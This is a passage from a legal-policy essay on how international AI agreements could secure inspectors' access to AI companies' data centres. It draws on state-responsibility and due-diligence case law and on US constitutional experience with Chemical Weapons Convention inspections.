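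Two longer studies from 2025 are optimistic about protecting secrets during verification. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose pairing verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked and could use to run computations on private data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that states "could eventually" verify compliance through six largely independent approaches while keeping models, data and code confidential. One approach relies on security features built into chips, two on devices attached to chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. But many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against attacks, and in November 2026 Shih and colleagues still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity.

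A state can therefore still truthfully say that no proven computation can substitute for a review of its company's training code. But it can allow a supervised reading on the company's premises, or shut the cluster down while the two sides argue. F's own description of its compliance would not be enough. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organisation's scientific advisers, says that self-reporting "does not replace the need for external oversight".

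### Clauses that would decide the question in advance

Governments negotiating an AI agreement could avoid most of these arguments through its wording. The simplest option is to require each party, without exception, to admit inspectors by a fixed deadline to any place, record or system the inspectors name. A state in A's position would then have nothing to interpret, and the inspectorate would not have to decide whether a secret was genuine.

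The main objection is espionage. If Chinese and American officials could demand training code from each other's companies, a promise of confidentiality would not reassure the companies, because an engineer who has understood a rival's method cannot forget it. Fear of spying has limited treaties before. Daley writes in War on the Rocks that inspections to verify a ban on nuclear tests offered both assurance and opportunities for spying. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive verification.

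Confidentiality rules have worked better with an international staff. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre. Model weights are probably harder to protect than a nuclear plant's secrets because they are so easy to copy.

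A managed-access clause addresses that fear, so more governments would probably accept it, and companies would have a reason to cooperate. The idea also has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong calls on Chinese and American scientists to develop independent checks that do not expose weights or trade secrets.

Protecting secrets unrelated to compliance causes delay and argument, because someone has to decide which secrets those are. That decision is hardest under a ban on dangerous capabilities. Negotiation also gives the company time to finish a training run or delete its logs. Drafters could reduce the problem by borrowing MIRI's default, so that the disputed chips stay off until the two sides agree. That would be expensive for an innocent company, and a rival government might request inspections just to interrupt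 its work. MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory gives some protection against this.

Because a state would owe inspectors access that a company controls, an agreement could include a duty to legislate. Each party would promise to pass a law compelling companies to admit inspectors, and to have it in place before the first visit. Other parties could read the statute and object while there was still time to fix it. But a state might pass the law, lose in court when a company challenged it, and then claim to have done everything it promised. The agreement should therefore specify that legislating is an additional obligation and does not satisfy the duty to provide access. Some governments would find this too risky, because they cannot predict how their judges will rule.

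The parties could also agree that no party may refuse access because of any person's property, trade secrets, privacy or contracts. For rights under A's own law, this would mostly repeat the rule in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention. But it would also cover rights under another country's law, and it would stop A from arguing that the treaty implicitly allows for secrecy. The tax treaties' rule on banks shows that governments will accept a narrow ban of this kind.

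Companies have reason to object, because the clause takes away their government's main reason for defending them and gives them nothing in return. Compensation for leaked secrets would be a fair exchange, although a company might struggle to prove that an inspector was the source. The clause could also contradict a managed-access clause in the same treaty, which would let the state protect the companies' secrets that this clause requires it to ignore. Drafters who want both could apply the ban only to refusals of entry and use managed access to govern what inspectors see inside.

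## When is a state responsible for a company that refuses inspectors?

If an AI agreement has no clause settling who is responsible, State A can argue that it did nothing wrong because Company F, not the state, turned the inspectors away. The inspectorate can respond by showing that F's refusal legally counts as A's own conduct, or by objecting to A's own failure to act. The second argument is usually easier because the inspectorate does not have to prove that A ordered F to refuse.

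### When a company's conduct becomes the state's

The Articles on State Responsibility treat companies as acting for themselves, with a few exceptions. Article 4 covers state organs, so if the data centre belonged to A's defence ministry, a refusal by the ministry's staff would be A's refusal. A private company does not become a state organ just because it is large or important to the economy.

Article 5 covers companies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they are exercising it. In the International Law Commission's example, a state is responsible for how a railway company uses its police powers, but not for how it sells tickets. If A's law had given F's guards public authority to decide who may enter a protected site, and they had used it to turn inspectors away, the refusal would be attributable to A, even if the guards had exceeded their powers.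 A guard who merely enforces F's rights as a building owner exercises no governmental authority.

The Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* quotes Article 8, which covers anyone acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. A would be responsible if its ministry called F and told it to keep the gates shut. Without an instruction, control is hard to prove. In 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to treat the massacre at Srebrenica as Serbia's own act, although Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb army considerable money and military support. Bosnia had not shown that Serbia directed or controlled the operations in which the killings took place. Subsidies and government contracts would therefore do little to make A responsible for F's refusal.

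Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The main precedent is the *Tehran Hostages* case. In November 1979 militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran and held its staff. The International Court found no proof that the militants were acting for Iran when they seized the embassy, and it held that congratulations from Iranian leaders did not change this. But on 17 November Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the former shah for trial and returned his property. The Court ruled in 1980 that Iran's authorities had turned the occupation into an act of the state by approving it and deciding to prolong it.

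According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state does not adopt private conduct just by acknowledging that it happened or expressing approval. When A's foreign ministry tells the inspectorate that F has refused, it is only reporting a fact. A would adopt F's refusal if its minister announced that the data centre would stay closed until the inspectorate dropped its request for the training code, because A would then be using the refusal for its own purposes, much as Iran used the occupation.

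### The injunction is A's own act

Only F's refusal raises any doubt about attribution, because F is a private owner. The injunction that later barred A's officials from bringing the inspectors in came from a court, which is a state organ. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice again called it a "well-established rule" that the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's.

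This could decide the case under a treaty that only forbade parties to obstruct inspectors. If F merely locked its doors, A would not be in breach unless one of the exceptions applied. But if F won a court order preventing officials from escorting inspectors, A would be in breach, because a state organ would be obstructing the inspectors.

### A state-owned AI developer

State-owned enterprises held more than $2 trillion in assets in 2019 and make up about a quarter of the Fortune Global 500, according to Baetens (2021) in *Lifting the Corporate Veil between China and its State-Owned Enterprises*. Baetens attributes much of the growth to Chinese companies, finds the rules for state-owned enterprises unclear, and raises the possibility that states could use these enterprises to get around their own obligations.

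Suppose State A owns all the shares in Company G, which trains AI models, and G refuses inspectors. Ownership alone does not make the refusal an act of State A. The International Law Commission cites a dispute over a state-owned oil company that had taken foreign property. The tribunal did not attribute the taking to the state because there was no proof that the state had used its shareholding to direct the company to take the property. In other cases, tribunals attributed a company's conduct to the state because the government had used its ownership to bring about a particular result.

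The inspectorate would therefore need evidence about the decision to refuse, such as a minister's message to G's chairman or a board resolution carried by the government's votes. Outsiders will rarely obtain such evidence. General government influence over G's business would not be enough, and neither would an official's approval of G's security plan, unless the plan excluded inspectors.

Even if G's managers acted alone, A could hardly claim that it had no means of making G cooperate, because a sole shareholder can usually replace a company's directors. State ownership may matter less for attribution than for judging whether the state tried hard enough.

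### A promise of access and a promise of effort

Where a treaty says that each party "shall provide access", a party must secure access, not just try to. If company F refuses inspectors, state A breaches the treaty through its own failure to provide access. The inspectorate can therefore concede that F acted alone and without government encouragement, and still show a breach.

A treaty might instead say that each party "shall take measures to prevent companies from obstructing inspectors". This is an obligation of conduct, which A meets by exercising due diligence. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice explained that a state which fails to regulate private actors with due diligence is responsible for its own failure, so "the question of attributing the conduct of private actors" does not arise. F's refusal therefore does not by itself put A in breach, and the inspectorate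 would need to examine what A did about F.

The inspectorate has to prove much more under a duty of conduct than under a duty of result. It can establish a breach of a duty of result by showing little more than that the deadline passed without access. To establish a breach of a duty of conduct, it has to show what A's officials knew, what they could have done and when they acted, and most of that evidence is in A's files.

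A treaty's verb does not always show which kind of duty it creates. "Ensure" sounds like a guarantee, but an international tribunal held in 2011 that a state's duty to ensure a company's compliance was only a duty to make its best efforts. One paragraph of the Paris Agreement on climate change contains both kinds. It requires each party to prepare and communicate a national plan, which a government either does or does not do, and to "pursue domestic mitigation measures", which the International Court read as an obligation of conduct. The Court also warned that the distinction is not strict, that neither kind of duty is automatically more demanding, and that each provision needs to be read on its own terms.

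Drafters can make an obligation of conduct stricter by specifying the conduct. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) argues to the International Law Commission, of which he is a member, that once a rule establishes what diligence requires, performing that conduct becomes the relevant result. If the AI agreement required each party to apply for an entry warrant within 12 hours of a refusal, a party that applied after 20 hours would be in breach, even if its officials had worked hard in the meantime.

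### The *Alabama* and the plea of weak laws

The idea that a state must exercise due diligence over private companies goes back to a dispute about shipbuilders. During the American Civil War, British yards supplied the Confederacy with cruisers that attacked Union merchant ships. The most notorious, the *Alabama*, reportedly captured and destroyed seventy vessels. Britain was neutral, and the United States held it responsible for the losses. In the 1871 Treaty of Washington, the two governments agreed to arbitrate and set the rules the arbitrators should apply. Under these rules, a neutral government had to use "due diligence" to prevent anyone in its territory from fitting out a ship that it had reasonable ground to believe was meant for war against a friendly power, and to stop such a ship from leaving.

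The Tribunal of Arbitration's *The Geneva Award in the “Alabama” Claims* of September 1872 held that a neutral government had to exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for the warring sides. American diplomats had warned Britain about the *Alabama* while it was being built at Liverpool. Britain took no effective measures in time, and its order to detain the ship came too late to carry out. Britain's pursuit of the ship also failed, and British colonies later admitted the *Alabama* to their ports when they should have proceeded against it.

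Britain pleaded that its law had not given it enough power to act. The arbitrators rejected this, holding that the government "cannot justify itself for a failure in due diligence" on that ground. American counsel had also pointed out, in an argument printed in The London Gazette, that Britain's own lawyers insisted ministers could lawfully stop suspicious ships on their own responsibility. If that was true, counsel argued, Britain had failed to use a power it had. A would face the same dilemma if it said its inspection statute was too weak, because either its officials had other powers and did not use them or its legislature should have supplied some.

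The case of a second cruiser, the *Florida*, is a precedent for State A's injunction. A court in Nassau, in the British Bahamas, had acquitted the ship, then named the *Oreto*. The Tribunal of Arbitration held by four votes to one that the acquittal could not relieve Britain of responsibility.

But the arbitrators did not blame Britain for every ship that got away. The *Shenandoah* left London as a merchant vessel, the *Sea King*, and became a warship only near Madeira. The arbitrators agreed unanimously that Britain had shown no lack of diligence up to that point. The *Shenandoah* later secretly recruited men in Melbourne, and the arbitrators voted three to two to hold Britain responsible for the ship's actions after it left Melbourne. They unanimously cleared Britain over five other cruisers, including the *Georgia* and the *Sumter*. The award was $15.5 million in gold, and the British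 arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, refused to sign it.

The award is a limited precedent. The two governments had agreed the rules in their own treaty and promised to observe them towards each other in future, but Britain did not accept that they had been law when the ships sailed. A 1907 convention on neutrality at sea required governments only to use "the means at their disposal". The rejection of Britain's plea remains a stronger precedent, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention later barred states from citing internal law to excuse breaking a treaty.

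### What a state must know and be able to do

In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it concluded in 1949 that Albania must have known about them. Albania therefore had to warn ships. Its lookouts had reported the warships almost two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time for a warning, but the authorities gave none. A prompt warning would apparently have been enough, since the Court did not say that Albania had to clear the channel or catch whoever had mined it.

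The Court based its ruling partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, derives two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing it. A state does not automatically know of everything that happens on its territory.

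State A could not dispute for long that the knowledge condition is met. It would learn from the inspectorate's request which site the inspectors want to see, and from a complaint that F has refused them. A could more plausibly say that, before any request, it did not know F was preparing to resist.

The *Tehran Hostages* judgment shows how a court may assess a state's capacity to act. Before considering Khomeini's decree, the Court held that Iran had already broken its duty to protect the embassy, because its authorities did nothing during the attack despite repeated calls for help. They evidently had the means to act, since they had dealt quickly with an attack on the same embassy in February 1979. If A had got inspectors into a rival company's data centre within a day the previous year, the inspectorate could similarly argue that A was able to do it again.

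Serbia also lost part of the Bosnian case, even though the killings were not attributable to it. The Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent genocide, and the Court described this as an obligation of conduct. A state must "employ all means reasonably available" to it, and how much it must do depends largely on its capacity to influence the people involved. Serbia had considerable influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders and knew of a serious risk of genocide, but did nothing to prevent it. A genuine effort might have satisfied the duty even if the massacre had still happened.

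The Court added that a state cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed. A would therefore have to appeal against the injunction even if its lawyers expected to lose, unless the appeal were so hopeless that no reasonable government would bring it.

### Rules for private companies

*Pulp Mills* is the clearest example of a state that did enough. A Finnish company, Botnia, had built a large pulp mill on the Uruguayan bank of the River Uruguay, and Argentina complained of pollution. In 2010 the International Court held that Uruguay had to adopt appropriate rules, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and supervise public and private operators, for example by monitoring what they did. Uruguay had set standards, assessed the mill's environmental effects and collected monitoring data. Argentina had to prove a lack of diligence and could not, so this part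 of its claim failed.

Uruguay still lost on a different point. The treaty governing the river required it to inform a joint commission before authorising the mill, and it had not done so. Its diligence on pollution did not excuse that failure. Similarly, A might do everything reasonable to make F comply and still breach a separate duty to notify the inspectorate of a refusal within a fixed time.

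The 2011 seabed opinion dealt with a situation closer to State A's, because the companies were to do the work and the states had promised to control them. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the ocean floor beyond national waters needs a sponsoring state, which must ensure that the company obeys the rules. Nauru, a small Pacific state that wanted to sponsor a mining company, worried that it would have to pay for any damage the company caused. The question of a sponsor's liability went to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

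The chamber answered that a sponsoring state must "deploy adequate means" and "exercise best possible efforts" to make a company comply, but need not guarantee that it will (quoted in Ridings, *Due Diligence in International Law*, 2025). Under the law of the sea convention, a sponsoring state is not liable for a company's violations if the state has adopted laws and taken administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for securing compliance. The chamber added that a contract with the company cannot replace legislation, that the state must keep its measures under review, and that riskier activities require more diligence.

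It also held that rich and poor sponsors generally have the same responsibilities, because companies might otherwise register in whichever state supervised them least. AI developers could also choose the states with the weakest supervision. A small country that had attracted an enormous data centre with cheap electricity would struggle to excuse weak supervision by arguing that it had too few officials.

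The International Court brought these cases together in its climate opinion, which is advisory and does not bind states as a judgment does. It said that the measures a state needs "may include putting in place a national system", with legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and that the state must be vigilant enough to make the system work. A state is responsible if it fails to take all the measures within its power to prevent significant harm, but not simply because the desired result is not achieved. The Court gave the example of a state that had not taken the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private companies' emissions.

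The Court allowed for differences in national capabilities but called the standard for protecting the climate "stringent" because the threat is serious. Ridings points out that nobody has explained what a stringent standard requires that an ordinary one doesn't.

An inspectorate would want to argue for the stringent version of due diligence in AI cases. The *Alabama* arbitrators tied diligence to risk, and a resolution of the Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, counts "a low probability of disastrous impacts" as a risk that states must guard against. But the resolution concerns the environment beyond national borders, and Oyarzábal warns against treating environmental law as a template for everything else. Specifying the required level of effort in an AI agreement would be safer than leaving a tribunal to borrow one from climate law.

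### What diligence would require of State A

If A had promised only to take "all measures within its power" to secure access, it would need a statute compelling companies to admit inspectors and produce records, and the statute would have to be in force before the first request. It should also cover F's landlord and any cloud company whose machines F rents, since either could hold the keys or the records. A contract in which F promised to cooperate would not replace the statute, just as a contract was not enough for a state sponsoring seabed mining.

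Licensing can make the duty harder to evade. A could require every large data centre to hold a licence whose conditions oblige the operator to accept inspection, preserve its computing records and name someone who can open the building at any hour. F would then risk losing its licence whenever it refused an inspection.

A would also have to check that companies met these conditions, because an unenforced rule would not meet the standard in *Pulp Mills*. Its officials might visit F twice a year, confirm that the records exist and rehearse an international inspection. If they had never visited, and the inspectors found that F had kept no records, A would be partly at fault.

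Penalties have to be large enough to make a company admit inspectors. If each of F's 100,000 chips earned $2 an hour, the data centre would bring in $4.8 million a day. F might then be willing to pay a fine of $500,000 a day for the few weeks it needed to finish training a model. A would need heavier fines, personal penalties for executives or the power to suspend the licence.

The last element is speed, and Britain acted too slowly with the *Alabama*. With 72 hours available, A could order F to comply on the first morning, apply for an entry warrant the same afternoon and have police at the gate the next day. If F sought an injunction, A's lawyers would need to oppose it, ask for an urgent hearing and appeal at once if they lost. Waiting three weeks to appeal would suggest that the government was content with the loss.

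### When a diligent state is not responsible

If A had done all this and inspectors still could not get what they wanted, A would not have breached an obligation of conduct. F's engineers might have deleted the only key to an encrypted archive minutes before the police arrived. If A had had no warning of this, had required F to keep backup keys and had then prosecuted those responsible, its position would resemble Britain's before the *Shenandoah* reached Melbourne. A would still have to look for other ways to get the information.

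The injunction makes A's defence much harder. Even if A's ministry acted quickly and well, A's court stopped it, and a tribunal would judge the state as a whole. Not every adverse ruling would show a lack of diligence, though. A judge who suspended entry for a day to hear both sides would probably be acting reasonably, particularly if the order required F to preserve its records. But an open-ended ban covering the whole building would be hard to describe as an effort to secure access.

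An obligation of conduct can therefore leave nobody responsible. The seabed chamber recognised that a mining company might be unable to pay for all the damage it caused, while its sponsor had been diligent and owed nothing. The chamber suggested a trust fund for those cases. Money would not solve the problem under an AI agreement, because inspectors who have not seen the records still do not know whether F exceeded the limit on training. Governments that want reliable inspections have good reason to insist on an obligation of result for entry to the building, where the state can use force, and to accept best efforts only for things such as encrypted files that force may not recover.

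### Is due diligence a general duty?

Lawyers disagree about whether states owe each other due diligence in general or only where another rule requires it. UNIDIR reports that some treat due diligence as a principle of international law, others as an independent obligation, and others as a standard of conduct attached to other duties.

The case for an independent obligation rests largely on *Corfu Channel*, where the Court stated the duty in broad terms, not limited to mines or the sea. Several governments have used the same wording to explain how international law applies to cyberattacks launched from a state's territory. Other governments resist this. A United Nations expert group adopted a similar norm for cyberspace in 2015 but called it voluntary. The group's 2021 report added that states do not have to monitor all digital activity on their territory, according to UNIDIR.

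On the narrower view, due diligence only measures how well a state performs a duty it already has under a treaty or custom. In *Pulp Mills* and the Bosnian case, a treaty supplied the duty. In *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021) accepts that this is the conventional understanding but proposes changing the law. Due diligence would become part of the general law of state responsibility and help decide when a state answers for private conduct. The International Law Commission considered diligence while drafting the Articles on State Responsibility but left it out.

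Attempts to settle the matter have been slow. The International Law Association (ILA), a private body of lawyers, set up a study group on due diligence. In the *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, French and Stephens (2014) asked whether different fields of law share a common understanding of the standard. According to Oyarzábal, the group eventually stopped work because it lacked a workable method for comparing the fields. The International Law Commission took up the topic in 2025 and appointed Ridings to lead the work. Her first report followed in 2026, and the Commission's guide, *Due diligence in international law*, still lists the project as in progress. Ridings has found support for both views in state practice, and has asked whether a duty of diligence might reintroduce fault, which the Commission had removed from the general conditions for state responsibility.

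The disagreement has limited bearing on inspections. Even on the broadest view, a state must prevent only acts that are contrary to other states' rights, and without a treaty no state has a right to inspect a company's data centre in another country. A general duty might require A to act if it learned that someone was using F's computers to attack a foreign power grid, but it would not require A to let foreign inspectors read F's code. The AI agreement has to create that obligation, and it can also specify how much effort A must make to meet it.

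### Due diligence and AI companies

Recent writing on AI and due diligence mostly concerns war and covert operations. Under Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, states undertake to "respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. Roscini argues in *Military AI and Common Article 1* that this requires states to regulate companies that develop military AI, but not to guarantee that those companies will always comply. Roscini recommends legislation requiring legal assessments during development, procurement contracts that demand testing, duties to inform military users about a system's limits, and checks before export. Several of these measures could also support an inspection system. For example, a government that buys AI from F could make access for inspectors a condition of the contract.

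A state's responsibility can begin before anyone uses a system. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that states are responsible if they fail to ensure, during development or procurement, that military AI complies with their international obligations. On similar reasoning, a state that licensed a data centre whose design made inspection impossible could be at fault before any inspector arrived, but only if the AI agreement contained a duty that applied at the planning stage.

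The most practical proposal is to regulate the companies that rent out computing power. *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) examines how states could meet their due diligence obligations by regulating these providers, which can identify customers, preserve records and restrict access. It does not claim that the providers themselves owe a general duty of diligence under international law. The proposed rules would become stricter with greater potential harm and with greater provider control over the machines.

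The proposal targets AI-enabled influence operations and cyberattacks, but the same measures would help State A if F rented its computers instead of owning them. A could require the provider to keep its own record of which jobs ran on which machines, so that F could not defeat an inspection by deleting its copy. A could also order the provider to suspend F's access until the inspectors had finished. If A had these options and tried neither, it would have trouble showing that it had used all the means within its power.

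## Do governments have the power at home to let inspectors in?

A government can promise other states access to company sites before its own officials have any right to enter them, and the promise still binds it. If State A's law doesn't let its officials enter Company F's site without the company's consent, State A has to change the law.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required the United States to submit a declaration about its chemical industry by July 1997. Arms Control Today reported that the version submitted that May left out commercial plants because Congress had not passed the law that would make companies supply the information. Congress passed it in October 1998, but federal agencies then argued over their responsibilities, and the Commerce Department did not issue its regulations until 30 December 1999. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry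 Regulation*, the regulations ended more than two years of "technical" non-compliance. Smithson's *Still Rudderless*, a 1999 assessment of the treaty, called such language a euphemism for breaking a binding obligation.

The treaty's inspectorate had planned to visit American plants in 1999 but moved some of those inspections to other countries, which annoyed governments whose companies received the extra visits. Smithson reports that several, including China, France and Germany, threatened to stop inspections at home until the United States declared its industry. The first inspection of an American company took place in May 2000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of such inspections.

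### Warrants for business premises

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. In 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to inspect the working areas of Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; it had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled for the owner, five to three.

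The Court also made the necessary warrant fairly easy to obtain. A judge can issue an administrative warrant if the agency shows that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, even without evidence that the business broke the law. An AI inspectorate that visited every data centre above a certain size once a year, or drew sites at random, would probably meet this standard.

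In a few industries, inspectors need no warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a Brooklyn junkyard, the Court allowed warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, needs to inspect without warrants, and is bound by a law that limits inspectors' discretion much as a warrant would. Pilon, a constitutional scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that this lets agencies "bootstrap themselves out of the Fourth Amendment", because the more heavily a government regulates an industry, the less it needs a judge's permission to search it.

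The Court has since kept the exception narrow. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down, by five votes to four, a city rule that made it a crime for hotels to refuse to show police their guest registers on demand. The rule was invalid because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The majority counted only four closely regulated industries in the Court's past decisions: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. The government could argue that frontier AI poses a greater danger to the public than hotels do. F would answer that its industry has no long history of close regulation. Congress would take a risk if it built an inspection system that depended on the government winning that argument.

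*Patel* does help inspectors in that the majority noted that police could guard a hotel's register while they waited for a hearing. Officials might similarly stop F's staff from altering its computing records until a judge ruled.

### Compensation for exposed secrets

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides, and objected when the agency proposed to disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

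The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing secrets submitted in that period could be a taking that required payment. After 1978, the statute set out how the agency might use and disclose companies' data. A company that applied for registration accepted those terms and could not claim a taking.

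An AI statute could give F the same kind of notice. But in a 2015 case about raisin growers, the Court stressed that permission to sell a dangerous pesticide was a special government benefit, whereas selling raisins was not. F's lawyers would say that training a model on the company's own computers is more like selling raisins. A licensing system would strengthen the government's reply. In 2021 the Court treated a rule that let union organisers onto farms as a taking, but indicated that reasonable health and safety inspections required as a condition of a licence would generally not be one.

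In *Monsanto*, the Court also held that an owner cannot get an injunction against a lawful taking for public use if it can sue for compensation afterwards. If State A had the same rule, F could not have blocked the inspectors merely because they might learn its secrets.

### The 1990s argument over chemical inspections

American lawyers were debating these problems before the Chemical Weapons Convention was finished. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton, Tanzman and Kellman, 1992), a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, warned that a judge could put the United States in breach by refusing a warrant for a challenge inspection of a declared plant. It therefore proposed regulating such plants closely enough that inspectors would not need warrants. Under the proposal, government contractors and licensees would waive their objections in advance.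 Courts would be unable to issue injunctions against inspections, but companies could claim damages and seek compensation for lost trade secrets through an administrative process.

Critics thought this gave up too much. Rotunda, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued that the United States could not give foreign inspectors a search power it did not have itself. Rotunda pointed out that compensation can make a taking of property lawful, but not an unreasonable search. Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, similarly objected that a 1997 bill to bar courts from stopping inspections was unconstitutional.

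Rotunda also argued that gaps in the inspection system made it harder to defend in court. The Supreme Court had recently struck down drug tests for political candidates in Georgia, partly because candidates could easily evade them. Inspectors under the chemical treaty could examine lorries leaving a site but not private cars, although a car boot can hold enough nerve agent to kill many people. Stockton's study had recommended exempting private cars to protect drivers' constitutional rights. On Rotunda's reasoning, that exemption could make the whole search less reasonable, because inspectors would be less likely to find anything.

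Pilon endorsed a different objection, from the law professor John Yoo. The Constitution requires people who exercise federal power to be ultimately accountable to the American public, and Yoo argued that employees of an international organisation were not. Requiring a federal judge to approve each search might solve this, but Pilon feared that other countries would demand equivalent limits and the inspections would stop being useful.

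Supporters replied that the inspections were meant mainly to confirm that plants were not making weapons, and only secondarily to punish anyone. Kellman expected courts to tolerate more intrusion when the main purpose was confirmation. The argument is stronger for routine visits than for challenge inspections, which start from a suspicion about a particular site.

The companies mostly supported the treaty. Carnahan reported in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (1991) that the chemical manufacturers' association backed a global ban but worried about losing proprietary information. Carnahan noted that the planned inspectorate could dismiss or withhold pay from an inspector who stole secrets, but could not imprison anyone, and suggested that it waive such an inspector's immunity from prosecution.

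The U.S. Senate (1997) addressed both concerns when it consented to ratification. If an inspector leaked an American company's secrets and caused a loss, and the inspectorate did not waive immunity, the United States would withhold half its annual contribution until the parties resolved the matter. The Senate also required warrants for inspections that a company refused. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the warrant rules as a compromise that Republican senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms extracted from the Clinton administration.

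### Consent, then a warrant, then penalties

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, turned the compromise into a procedure. The government must first ask for the owner's consent, which can be withheld "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government can apply to a federal judge for a warrant, normally without the company present.

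For a routine inspection, the judge "shall promptly issue" an administrative warrant if the government's sworn statement covers the required points, including the purpose of the visit, the areas and documents to search, and how the inspectorate chose the site. For some kinds of plant, the inspectorate must have chosen the site at random, for example with software that weights the choice by geography and by information the inspectorate already has. Random selection of this kind is the sort of neutral plan that *Barlow's* requires.

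Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal. The Act originally set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each day of violation, and a knowing offender can also go to prison for up to a year. The original maximum fine would be only about 0.5% of F's assumed revenue of $4.8 million a day. The threat of prison would probably do more to change an executive's mind.

The Act also protects the companies being inspected. The U.S. Code's *Inspections* subchapter provides for facility agreements, which list in advance the areas, computers and records that inspectors may and may not see. A facility's owner can help prepare for the negotiations over its agreement and, as far as practicable, observe them. A company can sue the United States if an inspector's actions take its property without compensation. The president must report to Congress each year on any claimed losses of trade secrets.

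The rule that inspections may not extend to research, pricing or patent data "unless required by the Convention" would suit an AI statute well. It keeps such data secret by default but gives inspectors access where the treaty requires it. A statute that exempted research data outright would exclude much of what an AI inspectorate might need.

Congress rejected another device that Stockton's study had favoured. The Act forbids the government to make anyone waive constitutional rights over inspections as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. If an AI statute copied that rule, the government could not make F's contracts or licences conditional on advance consent to inspections.

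### Where American law falls short of the treaty

Challenge inspections require a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis to believe that a violation of the Act has occurred. The treaty does not require the state requesting an inspection to meet that standard. A foreign government could therefore make a request that is valid under the treaty, and an American judge could still have to refuse the warrant for lack of evidence.

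The treaty's constitutional qualifier would excuse the United States only if the Constitution itself required criminal probable cause. Stockton's study suggested that the lower standard for administrative warrants could work for undeclared sites, while Hersey and Ventura argued that administrative warrants did not fit challenge inspections at all. If the study was right, a refusal for lack of criminal probable cause would rest on a statute that demands more than the Constitution does, so the qualifier would not cover it.

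The US president may also refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". Smithson wrote in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1998) that this power directly contradicted the duty to accept challenge inspections anywhere in the country. The administration's defenders called the provision standard language or predicted that no president would use it. But under the chemical weapons treaty, only the Executive Council can block a request for a challenge inspection.

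The Act also bans sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories, as the Senate had demanded. Inspectors carry their own instruments and would rarely need outside analysis, but the treaty lets them send samples to laboratories the inspectorate has approved. An independent laboratory's result could settle whether a state had cheated, but other governments might not trust an American test of an American sample. A similar ban on sending AI workloads abroad would conflict with the MIRI draft's plan to rerun companies' workloads at the agency's own facility.

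A less conspicuous provision narrowed a definition, so fewer plants had to make declarations. According to Smithson, American officials and companies had informally agreed with other governments that mixtures containing at least 30 per cent of certain chemicals should count towards declarations. Congress set the threshold at 80 per cent. An AI statute could weaken a treaty in the same way by defining "large data centre" too narrowly.

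These provisions drew strong criticism. José Bustani, who led the inspectorate, told the New York Times that restrictions on inspections would "seriously undermine" the treaty. Smithson reports that two other countries told Bustani they would copy the ban on exporting samples. Senator Pete Domenici warned that the United States could not hold others to standards it would not meet. The Senate had declared in its own resolution that it expected compliance "measured by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply".

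No party appears to have brought a formal legal challenge against the veto or the sampling ban. Challenge inspections have apparently never been used, so no president has had one to refuse. The lack of a legal challenge is therefore weak evidence that other parties accept the American position.

### Getting a warrant before the deadline

If an owner refused consent 12 hours into the chemical treaty's 108-hour limit for access, the government would have 96 hours left to obtain a warrant and enforce it. American judges can issue search warrants by telephone and can decide a well-prepared application within hours.

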